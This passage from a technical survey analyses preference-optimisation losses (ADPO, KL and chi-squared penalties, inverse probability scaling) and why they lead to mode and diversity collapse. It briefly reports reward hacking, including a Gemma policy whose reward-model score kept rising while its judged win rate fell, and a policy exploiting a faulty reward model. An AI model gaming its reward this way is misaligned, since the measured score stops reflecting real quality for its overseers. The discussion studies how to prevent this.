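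w · E_accepted[ log π(y) ] − (1 − w) · E_rejected[ log π(y) ] − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where w runs from 0 for rejections only to 1 for acceptances only. With acceptances only, this is supervised learning and needs no KL term. With rejections only, the KL term preserves everything that nobody rejected.

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain only rejections of B. Below β = 2, the objective has no maximum and B's probability goes to zero. At β = 2, the optimum gives B zero probability, and at β = 4 it gives B 33%. The derivation also gives β = 2 whenever half of sampled answers are rejects, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues used that value for their rejection-only runs.

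Experiments on simulated control tasks confirm that the threshold matters. Learning from rejections required β above about 1 and collapsed quickly without the KL term, while learning from acceptances was insensitive to β. On a robot-stacking task, imitating 140,000 recorded episodes, many of them poor, earned an average reward of 24. Adding a loss on accepted actions raised this only to 26, while adding a loss on rejected actions raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93.

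They also trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 chat prompts, sampling four answers to each and labelling the two with the highest reward-model scores as accepted and the other two as rejected. The policy improved with either kind of label alone and fastest with both. The policy trained on both was also the quickest to exploit the reward model. Its reward-model score kept rising while its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell partway through training.

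Abdolmaleki and colleagues name the KL estimate as the main limitation, since learning from rejections needs either an exact value or many samples from the reference policy. For language models, they compute the KL exactly at each token, over the whole vocabulary. Even then, no fixed β can keep every rejected token's probability from going to zero. For example, if a rejected token had a reference probability of 10% and its context appears only once in the data, a policy flexible enough to fit that context separately needs β above 10 to prevent this.

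## Anchored preference optimisation with soft ranked targets

Anchored direct preference optimisation (ADPO; Wang, 2025) turns feedback into a target distribution over a list of answers, so one loss can handle votes, rankings and ratings. Proximalised preference optimisation instead reduces every kind of feedback to one score per answer. The ADPO loss has a finite optimum whenever the target gives every answer some probability. The experiments are much weaker than the derivation and do not establish that ADPO beats direct preference optimisation (DPO).

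### One loss for votes, ratings and lists

The developer first chooses a target distribution q over the listed answers. If 70% of voters prefer A to B, the target is 70% for A and 30% for B. With ratings, the developer can use the weights from noise-contrastive alignment, which are proportional to exp(r/α), so a smaller α puts more weight on the top answer. For the blue-sky ratings of 9, 8, 4 and 1, the targets are 73%, 27%, 0.5% and 0.02% at α = 1, and 45%, 35%, 13% and 6% at α = 4. A ranking alone doesn't show how far apart the answers are, so the developer must assign a score to each place before calculating these weights.

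On the policy's side, each answer's log-ratio ℓ_i is divided by a temperature τ and passed through a softmax:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ exp(ℓ_j/τ)

The loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, −Σ q_i · log p_i. Its gradient with respect to an answer's log-probability is (p_i − q_i)/τ, so training raises answers whose share p_i is below target and lowers those above it. Here τ plays the part of 1/β, which means that a small τ holds the policy close to the reference. (In identity preference optimisation, a small τ does the opposite.)

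Several earlier losses are special cases of this loss. With two answers, it is the DPO loss if the label is hard and conservative DPO if the label is soft. With a target computed from ratings, it is InfoNCA, one of the two noise-contrastive losses. Wang also recovers supervised fine-tuning and knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) by making the reference uniform.

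### The optimum for a list of three

The cross-entropy is lowest when p equals q. Since p_i is proportional to (π/π_ref)^(1/τ), raising both sides to the power τ gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · q(y|x)^τ

Suppose the reference divides its probability among three answers in the proportions 20%, 50% and 30%, and the target is 60%, 30% and 10%. At τ = 1 the products are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, which sum to 0.30. Dividing by that sum gives 40%, 50% and 10%. Other temperatures give:

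| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Target q | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimum, τ = 0.5 | 30% | 52% | 18% |
| Optimum, τ = 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Optimum, τ = 2 | 60% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| Optimum, τ = 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | Below 0.00001% |

As the last row shows, a large τ moves the policy past the target q, towards q's top answer. This contradicts Wang's claim that a large τ makes the policy track q more closely. DPO's common setting of β = 0.1 corresponds to τ = 10, so a moderate target can still produce diversity collapse. If the target comes from ratings, the optimum is π_ref · exp(τr/α), up to normalisation. This is the standard KL-regularised optimum with β = α/τ, so the two temperatures affect it only through their ratio.

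The formula also counts the reference twice if the target already contains it. Wang warns that using a teacher model as both reference and target gives a policy proportional to the teacher's probabilities raised to the power 1 + τ. At τ = 1, a teacher that splits two answers 70/30 produces a student that splits them 84/16.

At the optimum, the log-ratio gap between two answers is τ · log(q_i/q_j), which is finite if both targets are positive, as Wang's definition requires. Hard labels set some targets to zero, which violates this requirement and gives the loss the same degenerate optimum as DPO. Hard labels still do well in Wang's tests.

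Adding the same amount to every log-ratio in a list leaves the loss unchanged. Wang presents this as an advantage because it cancels the habits of generous or harsh annotators. It does cancel a constant shift, such as two points added to every rating, but not length bias, another of Wang's examples, because length differs between answers in the same list. This invariance also permits likelihood displacement, as in DPO.

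### A trust region around the target

A trust region, in reinforcement learning, is a limit on how far an update may take the policy from its previous version. Wang argues that the anchored loss provides one implicitly. Near the optimum, the loss exceeds its minimum by approximately

Var_q( ℓ − ℓ* ) / (2τ²)

where ℓ* is the log-ratio at the optimum and the variance weights answers by q. The loss therefore forms a bowl, and a smaller τ makes it steeper.

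This bowl has its minimum at the target. In the example above, the loss at the reference policy is 0.20 above its minimum, so the gradient pushes the policy away from the reference until it reaches 40%, 50% and 10%. Wang acknowledges this in the theoretical part, but later explains the experimental results by claiming that the geometry "constrains policy updates around the reference". That claim is wrong, because the bowl does not limit the size of an update. Any cross-entropy loss with a positive target has a bowl of this kind, including the one used in ordinary supervised learning.

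The loss also gets flatter around its minimum as the target becomes more certain. For a pair, its curvature there is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an even vote, about 0.01 for a 99% vote and zero for a hard label. Hard labels therefore provide no implicit trust region, so it can't explain good results with them.

### Twelve noisy settings

Wang tested the method on an artificial choice problem. Eight random numbers described a situation, another eight described each of four candidates, and a small neural network computed the true rewards. The models had 8,000 to 260,000 parameters and trained on 10,000 such lists, with ten random seeds per setting. There were four kinds of difficulty, each at three strengths:

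- Gaussian noise on the rewards, with occasional outliers ten times as large.
- Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) noise, which produces extreme values more often.
- Flipped labels, in 5%, 10% or 20% of cases.
- Distribution shift, where the test situations differed from those in training.

One list method used the noisy rewards directly in the softmax. Another first converted them to smoothed percentiles within the list, to limit the effect of outliers. If the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 100, the first method gives the last candidate a target of almost 100% at α = 1, while the second gives it about 79%.

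Wang's score, WinMass, is the average share p that the trained model gives to the truly best candidate. Random choice scores 0.25. In version 2 of the paper, under the heaviest Gaussian noise, pairwise training scored 0.770 with hard labels and 0.702 with soft labels, compared with 0.43 for a baseline called "standard DPO". Hard labels beat soft ones in eight of the 12 settings.

### Why hard labels did well

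Wang's explanation is that hard labels make the model either learn fully from a corrupted pair or ignore it, so they act as an outlier detector, while soft labels near 50% give weak gradients that dilute the signal. But Wang thinks soft labels help the model adjust its confidence under distribution shift.

The remark about weak gradients is correct at the start of training, when a soft label's weight is its distance from 50%. It is harder to see how the loss acts as an outlier detector. A hard label has an initial weight of 0.5 whether it is right or wrong, and the weight rises towards 1 if the policy later gives that label a very low probability, so the most suspect labels get the most weight.

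A simpler explanation is that WinMass increases with confidence as well as accuracy. If four candidates have true rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, a model that learns those rewards perfectly scores only 0.475 at a temperature of 1. A model that keeps the same ranking but inflates the gap to 5 scores 0.98.

Hard labels tend to inflate gaps in this way, but heavy noise removes most of the effect. If both kinds of label come from the noisy rewards, as the set-up implies, two candidates whose true rewards differ by 1 get an average hard label of about 74% and an average soft label of about 66% under the lightest Gaussian noise. Under the heaviest, the averages are 58% and 57%, so a model that averages over many similar pairs should learn nearly the same thing from either kind of label.

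The results under the heaviest noise are unstable. A later version of the paper reports 0.675 for hard labels and 0.725 for soft ones, which reverses the order. Hard labels now win in seven settings instead of eight. For hard labels, the change between versions is larger than the difference between label types in either version. Wang cautions that real votes from several annotators might favour soft labels. These experiments can't settle that because they include no human annotators who disagree.

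Researchers also disagree about the loss itself. Wang chose forward KL, the divergence of p from q, because it makes the policy cover every answer that the target supports, and calls this robust to noise. In *α-DPO*, Li, Yang and colleagues argue from work on image generators that this coverage makes a model sensitive to mislabelled pairs. Both effects appear if 20% of the labels for an otherwise unanimous pair are flipped, which makes the average target 80%. The better answer stays ahead and the gap becomes finite, but the fitted target now gives the worse answer 20%. Whether this counts as robust depends on whether the aim is to rank answers or to avoid bad ones.

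### A baseline that isn't DPO

Version 2 reports gains of 12% to 79% over "standard DPO". But that baseline has no reference policy, and real DPO does. Wang's derivation likewise obtains "standard" DPO only by making the reference uniform. Elsewhere Wang accepts that DPO has a reference, and claims that DPO anchors the difference between two answers while ADPO anchors each answer before comparing them. The two calculations give the same number:

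(a − a_ref) − (b − b_ref) = (a − b) − (a_ref − b_ref)

where a and b are the log-probabilities of the two answers. The anchored method with pairs and hard labels, which did best under the heaviest noise in version 2, is therefore DPO. The headline gain compares DPO with a version of DPO that has lost its reference.

The comparison is uneven even as a test of having a reference, because the anchored models' reference was first trained for 30 steps on clean data that the baseline never saw. Wang acknowledges that this may be unfair, and reports that an advantage of 8–15% remains with an untrained reference. With the trained reference, the medium-sized network's advantage in the same setting (medium Gaussian noise) was about 60% (0.716 against 0.440). The quality of the reference therefore seems to account for most of the gain, although Wang concludes that it is not the key factor.

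The scores also measure slightly different things. WinMass uses p, which depends on log-ratios, whereas the policy's choices depend on the reference too. In the three-answer example at τ = 1, the optimal policy would score 0.60 if A were the best answer, although it gives A a probability of only 0.40. The baseline has no reference, so its score is the share its policy gives the best answer.

Wang also found that the anchored method's advantage grew with network size. Its score rose from 0.516 with the smallest network to 0.718 with the largest, while the baseline stayed between 0.416 and 0.440. Wang's explanation is that anchoring stops large networks from memorising wrong labels. However, only the anchored method had the clean reference, so other explanations are just as good.

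Studies in this field often compare methods unfairly, using different training recipes for each. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* compared popular methods on several language models, giving them all the same training stages and the same tuning parameter. It found that the exact score each algorithm computes was not the main difference between them.

Wang writes in version 2 that list methods perform best in nine of the 12 settings, but the main table shows them doing so in seven. The abstract of a later version gives the figure as 11, but the results also changed, and the version doesn't explain the earlier discrepancy. Wang had published seven versions by 12 January 2026, and the abstract of the last one gives no count.

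### Fixed and moving anchors

The later version also compares two kinds of reference, which Wang calls anchors. Both begin with 30 steps of training on lightly noisy data. The fixed anchor then stays frozen for all 80 passes over the data, while the moving anchor becomes a copy of the current policy every five passes. With the list loss, the scores were:

| Setting | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor |
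|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| Flipped labels | 0.740 | 0.785 |
| Distribution shift | 0.706 | 0.698 |

Wang concludes that moving anchors suit learning from noisy feedback because they let the policy explore. But a moving anchor also lets the target gaps add up from round to round, as in other methods that reset the reference. A score that rewards confidence in the best candidate can also rise when the policy has merely narrowed without learning better.

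A more informative comparison removes only the anchor from the list loss. Anchoring raised the score by 51% under Gaussian noise, 24% under heavy-tailed noise, 10% with flipped labels and 3.5% under distribution shift. This is the best evidence in the paper that a reference helps, though the reference still had its own training.

### Copying a robot controller

Wang then used the method for distillation on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. A large "teacher" network learned to control each robot, and its estimates of future reward ranked eight possible actions in each of 10,000 states. Smaller students learned from these rankings, with either their own starting policy as a fixed anchor or a running average of their recent versions as a moving one. Ordinary distillation, which copies the teacher's action probabilities, was the baseline. The average returns over five seeds were:

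| Robot | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,476.5 | −309.0 | 279.3 | 166.8 |
| Hopper | 1,169.8 | 36.9 | 177.3 | 855.6 |

On Hopper, the moving anchor recovered 73% of the teacher's return, which is substantial even with a spread of 269 between runs. On HalfCheetah, the best student recovered 3% and beat ordinary distillation only because that baseline failed completely. The difference between the two anchors there was smaller than the moving anchor's spread of 227.

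The anchored students also stayed closer to the teacher, with KL divergences between 0.62 and 10.45, compared with 17 and 30.5 for ordinary distillation. But a smaller divergence did not guarantee a higher return, since on HalfCheetah the student at 0.62 had a lower average return than the one at 10.45.

In an earlier account of the experiment, the HalfCheetah teacher had a return of only 53.5. A student anchored to it earned 206.7, which Wang described as 387% of the teacher's performance. No student outperformed the stronger teacher in the later version. That version's conclusion still recommends fixed anchors for distillation, although the moving anchor did almost five times better on Hopper.

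### Evidence from language models

None of these experiments involved text, and Wang named language models as the main open question. Wang first addresses it in version 7, reporting that a list-ranking variant outperformed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) by 30.9% on reasoning tasks with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Wang's follow-up, *APO* (2025), keeps the anchor. As the policy improves and becomes confident, APO moves gradually from forward KL to reverse KL, which concentrates on the target's best answers. Wang describes its results on mathematics problems with the same model only as "competitive" with GRPO.

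Related methods provide better evidence. InfoNCA, which uses the same loss with targets computed from ratings, beat DPO on MT-bench when both used all the answers in each list. This supports using soft targets over a list when the ratings are informative, but it does not show how well they work with bad labels. Wu and colleagues studied uncertain rankings on language models, but with their robust Plackett–Luce loss. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also fits a policy to a target over sampled answers, but does so in reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, where the policy generates new lists as it learns.

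Other researchers use a moving reference without Wang's loss. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, argue that DPO's static reference becomes less useful as the policy changes, and replace it with an adaptive one. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) similarly argues that, with noisy labels, an outdated reference can amplify false preferences. Its anchor is the current policy with a small adversarial perturbation, limited to a fixed radius. This keeps the anchor near the policy at every step but does not limit how far the policy moves from the original model.

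## Where the KL penalty does not prevent collapse

The KL-regularised objective always has a finite optimum, unlike many losses built on comparisons, but that optimum can be narrow or biased, and it can favour answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Training can also take exponentially long to reach it. Because the optimum is finite, people often treat the KL penalty as a safeguard against collapse. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, list response diversity among the things the penalty maintains, and blame preference collapse on its absence.

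### Keeping the entropy and dropping the reference

An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[ log π_ref(y|x) ]

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y|x), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more answers. The other part favours answers that the reference policy produces often. Xiao and colleagues attribute preference collapse to this part. In their example of apples and oranges, the share of "apples" stays at or above the reference's 90% for every β, although only 70% of people prefer them.

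They then ask which regulariser R would make the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly, with each answer's probability proportional to exp(r). For a prompt with k possible answers, the objective is the sum of π_i · (r_i + R(π_i)). At its maximum, the derivative is the same for every answer:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) = constant

If the policy matches the preferences, r_i is log π_i plus a constant. Since R + πR′ is the derivative of πR, the condition becomes

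(πR)′ = −log π + constant

Integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. C₁ is the same for every answer, and C₂/π averages to k · C₂ under any policy, so neither affects the optimum. The only regulariser that works is therefore −log π with a weight of exactly 1, and its average is the entropy. In the fruit example, the resulting policy gives "apples" a probability of 70%. Xiao and colleagues want this matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

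The regulariser produced unnatural text when applied directly. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model, was 2,344 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The probable cause is the number of possible answers. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense, and the discarded reference term had kept their probability low.

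Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only where the reference probability is at least α, and an ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. No long answer has a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens. If so, an answer's optimal probability still depends on the reference probabilities of its rarer tokens, and it matches the preference probabilities only approximately.

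They tested this version with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference and the reward model's for pairs of sampled answers. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. These are clear improvements, but 1.57 is still a large mismatch, equal to the divergence of a policy that always picks an answer that the reward model gives a 21% chance.

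The Llama model's answers also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average. An answer's −log π adds up over its tokens, so a policy can increase its entropy bonus by writing longer answers. The reported entropy, which must be a per-token average given these values, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The method matched preferences better while making the choice of each token less varied.

### An optimum with one mode

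GX-Chen and colleagues ask when the optimal policy gives high probability to every high-reward answer. If two answers have equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same as under the reference policy. But if their rewards differ by 0.5 and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e⁵, or about 148, so two answers that start equally likely end at 99.3% and 0.7%.

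The effects of the reward and the reference policy can also cancel. In one simulation, the better of two answers had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95, while the other had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05. The formula predicts equal probabilities at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The policy uses both answers only near the predicted value. It mostly gives the answer that the reference policy prefers when β is larger, and the one with the higher reward when β is smaller.

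Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) changes the formula for the optimal policy, but equally rewarded answers still keep the odds they had under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) state in their abstract that, under common settings, both directions of the penalty tend to concentrate the policy on a single high-reward region.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation, changes the rewards. In each batch, the trainer picks the good answer z that the reference finds most likely, and gives every other answer above a quality threshold the reward

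r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The reference probability of y then cancels in the formula for the optimum, so all good answers become equally likely. If "1" and "2" are both correct but the reference policy generates "1" nine times as often, "2" gets 0.22 more reward at β = 0.1, just enough to offset the nine-to-one odds.

GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for outputting either 1 or 2 in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. With the changed rewards, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

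A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was also trained on chat prompts and scored on creative questions by a reward model not used in training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scored 1.32, while the new rewards scored 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the reversed one, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct answers rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the reversed one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger increase exceeds the noise, and only slightly.

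Making all good answers equally likely carries the same risk as Xiao and colleagues' plain entropy term. An odd string that the reference model almost never generates gets as much probability as a natural answer if the reward model scores it above the threshold. The method therefore depends on a reliable threshold, which is easier to set when a program checks the answers.

Another proposal is to replace the KL divergence with a different f-divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest this because reinforcement learning on checkable problems often improves a model's first attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. This can make the optimum less steep, but Xiao and colleagues prove that the reference's bias remains under any f-divergence.

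Collapse can also occur when one kind of solution earns much more reward than the others. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group solutions into "strategies" that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. They prove that when the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty puts almost all its probability on that strategy. With four strategies that start equally common, the optimum under a KL penalty gives the best one more than 99% of the probability once its lead exceeds 5.7β, which is 0.23 at β = 0.04.

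In the paper's experiments, GRPO eventually suffered a sudden loss of accuracy with either penalty and without one. The paper's own method prompts the model with several ways to solve each problem and balances how fast each improves. It stayed stable on the mathematics contest AIME 2026 and raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models.

### Charging more for rare answers

Reward-model overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, is a different weakness of the penalty. A reward model is least reliable on answers that are rare in its training data. The KL penalty charges for the logarithm of an answer's probability ratio, v = π/π_ref, so making a rare answer 100 times as likely costs only 4.6β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the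 ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · ( E[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] − 1 )

Suppose the reference policy writes a nonsensical answer 0.1% of the time, and a faulty reward model scores that answer 1 and every other answer 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone writes the nonsensical answer 96% of the time. With both penalties, it does so 0.9% of the time. The combined penalty also limits how much more often the policy writes a rare answer that really is excellent, so the method gives up some improvement for safety. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the combined penalty lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, whereas the KL penalty alone allows a factor of about exp(R/β).

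The change adds little diversity among common answers. Two answers that start equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0, end with probabilities of 99.97% and 0.03% at β = 0.1, compared with 99.995% and 0.005% under the KL penalty alone.

To avoid training a reward model, Huang, Zhan and colleagues follow the derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a penalty defined by a function f, the reward at the optimum is β · f′(v) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The combined penalty has f(v) = ½(v − 1)² + v · log v, whose derivative is

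φ(v) = v + log v

The KL part has to stay because the chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula fails. DPO's log v becomes φ(v), and the loss for a pair is

−log σ( clip( βφ(v_w) − βφ(v_l) ) )

where v_w and v_l are the ratios of the winner and loser, and "clip" limits the difference to between −2R and 2R. This method is called chi-squared preference optimisation. On a hard label, DPO's loss pushes the gap towards infinity, while this loss is flat beyond 2R and stops pushing there. But it has no preference between a policy at that limit and one that never gives the losing answer.

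The theoretical guarantee concerns coverage. For any policy π*, let C be the average of π*/π_ref over the answers that π* writes. A policy that always gives an answer with a 5% reference probability has C = 20. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons, the trained policy's average reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

√( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can reach and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Only π* needs good coverage. Known guarantees for DPO instead depend on the worst-covered policy in the set.

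They also show that DPO with an added supervised loss, the method of Liu, Lu and colleagues, lacks this guarantee for realistic models. The guarantee's proof holds only if the set of policies contains every mixture of its members, which is not true of language models with a fixed architecture.

The guarantee for the chi-squared method has demanding conditions of its own:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, the paper proves that no method can achieve a guarantee based on covering only one policy.
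- The model can represent the optimal policy, and the implicit reward gaps under the new formula are bounded.
- The developer knows C well enough to choose β. Otherwise the bound contains C² in place of C.
- Rewards have a narrow range, since the constant contains e^(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5.

The bound also assumes that the reference policy generated the training answers and that n is large, so it offers little protection on a single pair. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the preferred answer's probability falls from 40% to 10%, yet at β = 1 the gap is 4.85 under the new formula before clipping and 4.61 under DPO. The displaced policy therefore counts as a success under both losses.

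Probability ratios are also hard to compute, which probably explains the numerical instability Viano and colleagues found with this penalty. An answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each token of a 200-token answer becomes 1.6 times as likely, the answer's ratio is about 10⁴¹, too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Clipping keeps such values out of the loss but removes the gradient that could correct them.

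### How the best answer loses probability

An optimum helps only if training reaches it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses gradient ascent on average reward when each answer has its own score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An answer's score then changes at a rate of

π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

The factor π(y) favours answers that are already common, as in this example:

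| Answer | Reward | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | 0.27 | +0.027 |
| Nearly as good | 0.9 | 70% | 0.17 | +0.119 |
| Poor | 0 | 20% | −0.73 | −0.146 |

The nearly-as-good answer's score rises more than four times as fast as the best answer's. After the softmax, the best answer's probability falls, even though the average reward rises.

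In coverage collapse, the best answer's probability later recovers, but it first becomes so small that the factor π(y) shrinks every update that could raise it. In the construction by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, training to within ε of the best possible reward passes through a stage at which the model needs exp(c/√ε) tries on average to find an optimal answer, for some constant c. The number of training steps is at least proportional to that number of tries. But the starting model needs at most six tries on average, so picking the best of 26 samples from it, with no training, would fail less than 1% of the time.

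A KL penalty to the starting model doesn't prevent this collapse. The penalty must be weak, with β at most on the order of ε, or the optimum will fall short of the required reward. It has no effect at the start of training, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference. Later, if the best answer has become 1,000 times less likely and β is 0.01, the penalty adds only 0.07 to that answer's effective reward. The update for that answer is also still scaled by its tiny probability. By the time the penalty has a significant effect, coverage is already exponentially worse.

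### Resetting the reference

Huang, Jiang and colleagues address this by combining a strong penalty with periodic resets of the reference. In their simulation on a modified version of the difficult problem, coverage kept improving with resets every 100 steps, while ordinary training plateaued for a long time.

For several algorithms with resets, the number of samples and training steps needed provably depends on the starting model's coverage. These algorithms include simplified forms of PPO and GRPO, the squared-loss method behind the Kimi models, and a version of REBEL that trains on its own samples. In this theory, the penalty for moving away from a recent reference model makes the optimisation efficient. Clipping plays a smaller part by limiting the statistical effect of large probability ratios.

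The proofs cover policies that are linear in fixed, pretrained features, so they don't directly apply to training a whole network. They also define coverage as the total probability of all optimal answers, so a policy that always writes the same correct solution has perfect coverage, even if hundreds of others exist. Resets can therefore fix coverage collapse without fixing diversity collapse, and can make diversity collapse worse as reward differences accumulate over the rounds.

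### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes removing the factor π(y) from the update. Its method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability and treats that probability as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Each score then changes at a rate of

r(y) − π(y) · ( sum of all rewards )

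In the table's example, the best answer's score now rises by 0.81, while the nearly-as-good answer's score falls by 0.43. Training settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards, with 53% for the best answer, 47% for the nearly-as-good one and zero for the poor one.

The paper's theorem on collapse covers only average reward without a KL term, so its claim that collapse is inevitable under the usual objective needs qualifying. Without that term, the probabilities of equally good answers can drift apart because the more common answer gets the larger update, although the drift slows as wrong answers disappear. A KL penalty counters this drift, but the paper argues that it needs careful tuning to do so.

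Making probabilities proportional to rewards also requires a reward scale with a meaningful zero. Ratings of 9, 8, 4 and 1 would give probabilities of 41%, 36%, 18% and 5%, but adding 5 to every rating would make them much more equal. Rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, so the method suits tests and checkable answers better than preference data.

In practice the trainer estimates an answer's probability by its share of a sampled group. If six of eight samples answer "1", two answer "2", and both answers are correct, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. GRPO then gives "1" an advantage of −0.58 and "2" an advantage of 1.73, whereas with unscaled rewards both advantages would be zero. But the scaling works only if answers repeat. If all eight samples are different essays, each has the same share, so the scaling doesn't change the advantages. It also can't help an answer that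 is never sampled, and an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight.

On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the scaled version found all four. *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*, a slide by Sinha, Elango and Liu for ICML 2026, also reports results on HypoSpace, a benchmark that requires many different valid hypotheses. With scaling, scores rose from GRPO's 16.0% to 43.9% on causal problems, from 26.9% to 90.0% on spatial ones and from 9.5% to 60.7% on Boolean ones. The slide notes that the scaling can't replace methods such as PPO that rely on a separate value model.

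The evidence from drug design is harder to interpret. GX-Chen and colleagues tested their own remedy on tasks with the same names, against the same standard algorithm, REINVENT. The table gives the number of distinct high-reward molecules each method found:

| Task and reward threshold | REINVENT (GX-Chen) | Mode anchoring | REINVENT (Sinha) | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
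| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 418 | 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 0 | 20 |

Inverse scaling beat its own baseline every time, but on three of the four rows it found fewer molecules than REINVENT did in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs. The set-ups may differ, so we can't use the table to rank the two remedies. It does suggest that much of the apparent gain from inverse scaling on ALL-AMIDE comes from a weak baseline.

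### What the penalty can preserve

One defence of the penalty is that its optimum excludes no answer that the reference can give, and that a larger β prevents extreme odds. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.5, keeping the worse one at 10% or more requires β to be at least 0.23. That value can be chosen, but it is far above the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common.

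Some evidence also suggests that the penalty works as intended. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces planning to finding a path through a network of points and trains a one-layer transformer on this task. Without a KL penalty, the variety of the policy's paths kept shrinking even after it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. Adding the penalty preserved diversity and helped the model solve new problems, if the starting model was already reasonably capable.

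The drawback was sometimes lower accuracy, as the formula for the optimum would predict. If the reference writes wrong paths 20% of the time and a correct path earns 1, the optimal policy still writes wrong ones 8% of the time at β = 1, but almost never at β = 0.1. The penalty preserves the reference's mistakes along with its variety, so it is most useful when the reference makes few mistakes.

When the reference model itself lacks variety, supervised fine-tuning can help. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure how often two independent model answers to the same prompt coincide, and divide this by the rate for human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. On three large social surveys, three of four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters started with median ratios between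 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on human responses, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured code similarity instead, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the chance that two answers coincide differs between any two distributions by at most the square root of their KL divergence. A policy that stays close to a varied reference must therefore remain varied. With a divergence of 0.01, the chance can change by at most 0.1. But the bound no longer limits the change once the divergence reaches 1, and a policy reaches about that divergence if each token of its 100-token answers becomes 1% more likely than under the reference.
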